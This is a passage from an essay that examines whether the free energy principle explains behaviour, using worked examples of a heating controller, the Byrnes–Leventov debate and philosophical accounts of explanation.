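The principle does not supply the value of g, which can be measured with a pendulum. If a pendulum one metre long takes 2.006 seconds to swing there and back, g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A ball thrown straight up at 10 metres per second should then rise 5.1 metres and come down after 2.04 seconds, if air resistance is negligible. These predictions could have turned out to be wrong, and nobody had to observe a thrown ball to make them.

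Friston and colleagues define the action of a path as the negative logarithm of its probability, given where it starts. Take the temperature reading that drifts towards 20 °C at half the gap per minute, with noise that adds a variance of 2 per minute. Its Lagrangian is:

L = ¼ [dy/dt + (y − 20)/2]² + constant

The action is lowest when the square bracket is zero, that is, when dy/dt = −(y − 20)/2. From 16 °C, the most likely path starts upwards at 2 °C per minute. A path that stays at 16 °C for a whole minute has an action one nat higher, so it is less likely. But we used the drift −(y − 20)/2 to write down the Lagrangian, so minimising the action only gives back the equation we already had for how the reading moves.

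This is less damning than it may seem, because the ball's Lagrangian also contains the force on the ball. A physicist can find a Lagrangian for almost any equation of motion in one variable, so least action by itself excludes very little. The comparison with free energy holds at this level, since both principles exclude very little until someone adds the details of a particular system.

Mechanics has predictive power because physicists build Lagrangians from a small set of quantities, such as masses, charges and the stiffness of springs, and keep the values they measure in one experiment when they model the next. Users of the free energy principle have no comparable set. They may give the same animal one prior when it looks for food and another when it sleeps, and the principle doesn't require them to carry any number from one model to the other.

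In a footnote, Friston and colleagues suggest that Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries with conserved quantities, may be a better analogy. For example, if the laws governing an isolated molecule are the same in every direction, its angular momentum stays constant. Because Noether's result is a theorem, no experiment can refute it, though an experiment can show that a particular system lacks the symmetry.

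The same distinction removes some confusion about whether the free energy principle is falsifiable. "Systems with these dynamics look as if they minimise F" is a mathematical statement, which one checks by examining the proof. "This cell has these dynamics" is an empirical claim that measurements could show to be false. Friston and colleagues accept that the principle may be falsifiable to the extent that it refers to a specific class of phenomena. A hypothesis about how the cell's parts do the minimising could be false even if the cell has these dynamics.

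Writers do not always distinguish these claims. Harkness quotes a statement that finding that descending signals in the brain did not carry expected precisions would "falsify the free energy principle". Such a finding would refute a version of predictive coding, but not the mathematics or the claim that the brain has the right kind of dynamics.

### Where the generative model comes from

A free energy model can work like the ball's Lagrangian if someone fixes its numbers without using the behaviour it is meant to explain. The simplest case is a controller whose designer stored a generative model in it, since we can read the numbers from its memory. For other systems, we can sometimes measure what the model is supposed to represent. Weather records supplied the probability of frost for the controller that protected a pipe, and statistics on life spans supplied the priors in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's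 study.

Fitting a model to behaviour is also legitimate if the fitted values are then tested on observations that weren't used to fit them. Physicists find a spring's stiffness by hanging a weight on it, then use the result to predict how fast the spring will bounce. Isomura and colleagues similarly used data from early sessions with cultured neurons to predict later sessions.

A problem arises when all of a model's parameters come from the behaviour to be explained. Baltieri and colleagues chose the precision in their model of the governor so as to recover the engineers' equation. This is a fair way to show that a match is possible, but it would be circular to conclude that the governor behaves as it does because it minimises this F.

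Redescription most often comes from choosing the prior after the event, because the prior also contains the system's goals. An observer can give a fish that stays near the surface a prior that favours the surface and, if the fish dives, say that the prior favours deep water at that time of day. To test the claim about time of day, the observer has to predict a dive on another day or find out what in the fish changes with the time.

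### What "it minimises F" adds for a heater

Suppose we know that a heater has an integral controller with a set point of 20 °C and a gain of 0.5, so its power rises by half a unit per minute for every degree the room is below 20 °C. What more can we predict if someone tells us that the controller minimises F?

Without further assumptions, the free-energy description makes no new predictions, because many combinations of the speed of action, k, and the prior and sensor variances, v1 and v2, give this gain. The predictions in the right-hand column of the table assume that k and v1 are both 1, and that the controller uses the actual variance of each sensor, which is 1 for its original sensor.

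| Change | Integral controller with gain 0.5 | Controller that minimises F with actual sensor variances |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a window | Power rises until the reading is back at 20 °C | The same |
| Someone holds the reading at 16 °C | Power rises by 2 units per minute | The same, once the estimate has settled |
| The reading drops suddenly to 16 °C and the estimate adjusts slowly | 2 units per minute from the start | 4 units per minute at first, then 2 |
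| A noisier sensor, with variance 3, reads 16 °C | 2 units per minute | 1 unit per minute |
| An engineer adds a second sensor with variance 3 | No prediction | A drop at the original sensor has three times the effect of the same drop at the new one |

The last row follows because F weights each error by its precision. Assuming the heater warms both sensors equally, the power should rise by about 1.7 units per minute if the original sensor reads 16 °C and the new one 20 °C, and by about 0.6 if the readings are swapped. A controller that averaged its sensors without weighting them would respond the same way in both cases.

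So the F description, unlike the engineer's, can predict how the controller will treat a sensor it has never had. But this prediction depends on the assumption about variances. If the controller ignored the noise in its sensors, someone could still say that it minimises F under a model with fixed variances. Without an assumption about variances, the claim that the controller minimises F is compatible with every result in the table.

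Even with the added assumptions, we still cannot predict what will happen if the weather becomes more changeable, because the prior represents both the room's expected temperature and the target. More variation in the room's temperature would be a reason for v1, its variance in the model, to rise. But a change in the weather is no reason for a controller to give less weight to staying at 20 °C.

### Byrnes and Leventov

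The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) makes a similar complaint from an engineer's point of view. Byrnes objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, down to the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart, but not to the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus together interpret the senses by approximate Bayesian inference, because that hypothesis could turn out to be false.

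Byrnes argues that we can derive every consequence of the free energy principle from its premises, without mentioning the principle itself. The same is true of Noether's theorem, but people who try to do physics without that theorem end up rediscovering it. Byrnes has yet to find a claim about how the brain works that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

When someone says that the principle implies that organisms do something, the post also suggests trying to imagine a simple thing that keeps itself intact without doing it. For example, a microbe in a pond where the temperature never changes and food is everywhere could survive on fixed chemical reactions and learn nothing about the pond. If the principle is true of this microbe, it cannot imply that organisms learn models of their surroundings. Learning may often be useful, but that depends on the organism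 and its surroundings.

Byrnes then asks what happens if a thermostat's switch is sticky, if the heater can turn on only once an hour, or if two thermostats control the same heater. Suppose the two thermostats are set to 19 °C and 21 °C. The room stays near 19 °C if the heater runs only when both call for heat, and near 21 °C if it runs when either does. Someone who thinks of the thermostats as predicting their set points might multiply two priors, N(19, 1) and N(21, 1), and get a prior centred on 20 °C, which is wrong for both circuits. A careful modeller would avoid this mistake, but only by working out what the circuits do and then choosing a prior to match.

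In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov (2023) argues that control theory suits systems that engineers design but gives an incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Leventov values the principle as a general framework that would provide one vocabulary for the goals and beliefs of very different agents, including AI systems whose design we cannot yet foresee. On this view, it is not a flaw that the principle covers bacteria as well as people.

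That is a fair defence of a vocabulary, but it doesn't answer the argument about the microbe, because a vocabulary that fits every agent can't be used to identify which agents learn models. Leventov concedes a good deal on this question and suggests treating active inference as "merely inspired by the FEP" rather than derived from it. An agent's preferences about the future, and its drive to act on them, then become assumptions of active inference. This agrees with Williams, since active inference must then be judged on its own evidence.

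Byrnes and Leventov also disagree about a lizard that moves to warm places when it is cold and to cool places when it is hot. Byrnes thinks it is clearer to say that the lizard learns from rewards than that it predicts a constant body temperature. Leventov replies that neither description is more normal than the other, and that scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behaviour. This seems right, but Leventov also makes a weaker argument, that active inference is preferable because it includes reward learning as a limiting case. A theory that includes its rival will fit whatever the rival fits, so it must also predict something the rival does not. If the lizard explored new places even when what it learned could not help it control its temperature, that would count against an algorithm that rewards only a comfortable temperature.

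Byrnes's last main objection is that perception and action need different kinds of learning. When a prediction fails, the senses show what the right prediction would have been, but nothing shows what the right action would have been. Leventov answers that perception exists to guide action, so we should study the two as one coupled system as well as separately. The heating controller supports both views. A single F gives the rules for its estimate and its power, but the rule for the power works only if more power raises the reading. F doesn't include that fact, so the controller would have to learn it in some other way.

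### What it would take to explain

On a mechanistic account, a free energy description explains a system's behaviour if its variables correspond to parts of the system and its equations to what those parts do. A part could be a large population of neurons that carries an estimate, as long as researchers can identify the population and show that it has the predicted effects. The heating controller with separate components for its estimate and errors meets this standard, but the plain circuit does not.

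A unificationist looks for theories that derive many facts from few assumptions. Philip Kitcher's version of this account also requires the pattern of derivation to be restrictive, because a pattern that could yield any conclusion unifies nothing. Free energy would meet this standard if parameter values estimated in one model carried over to another. Suppose researchers measure the weight, or precision, that a person gives to touch and vision when judging the size of a cup. A single F would connect perception with action if the same precisions also predicted how quickly the person corrects a slipping grip, but if each task needed its own precisions, the two models would share little more than notation.

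Interventionists, such as the philosopher James Woodward, think an explanation should tell us what would happen if someone changed something. Predicting what a system does next is not enough. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) illustrates this with two small networks. Each has three units that are either on or off, and each unit copies the last state of one unit with 75% reliability. In one network, the units form a loop in which unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2, and unit 1 copies unit 3. In the other, units 1 and 2 copy each other and unit 3 copies itself.

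When all the units are on, the two networks have the same probabilities for the next step, and so the same expected free energy if their preferences are the same. But if unit 1 is then switched off by hand, the probability that unit 3 is on two steps later is 37.5% in the loop and 62.5% in the other network, where unit 1 cannot affect it. Tanabe limits the result to one step from one starting state, and does not present it as a refutation of the free energy principle. The result shows that a free energy calculated from a single set of predictions can leave out the wiring that an interventionist wants to know about.

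A free energy description passes this test only if someone can change its quantities separately and get the results that the equations imply. The governor's description fails because its precision and learning rate affect the engine only through their product, and no part of the governor lets an engineer change one without the other. The description of the controller with a stored estimate passes because an engineer can hold the estimate fixed and see the heating change by the predicted amount.
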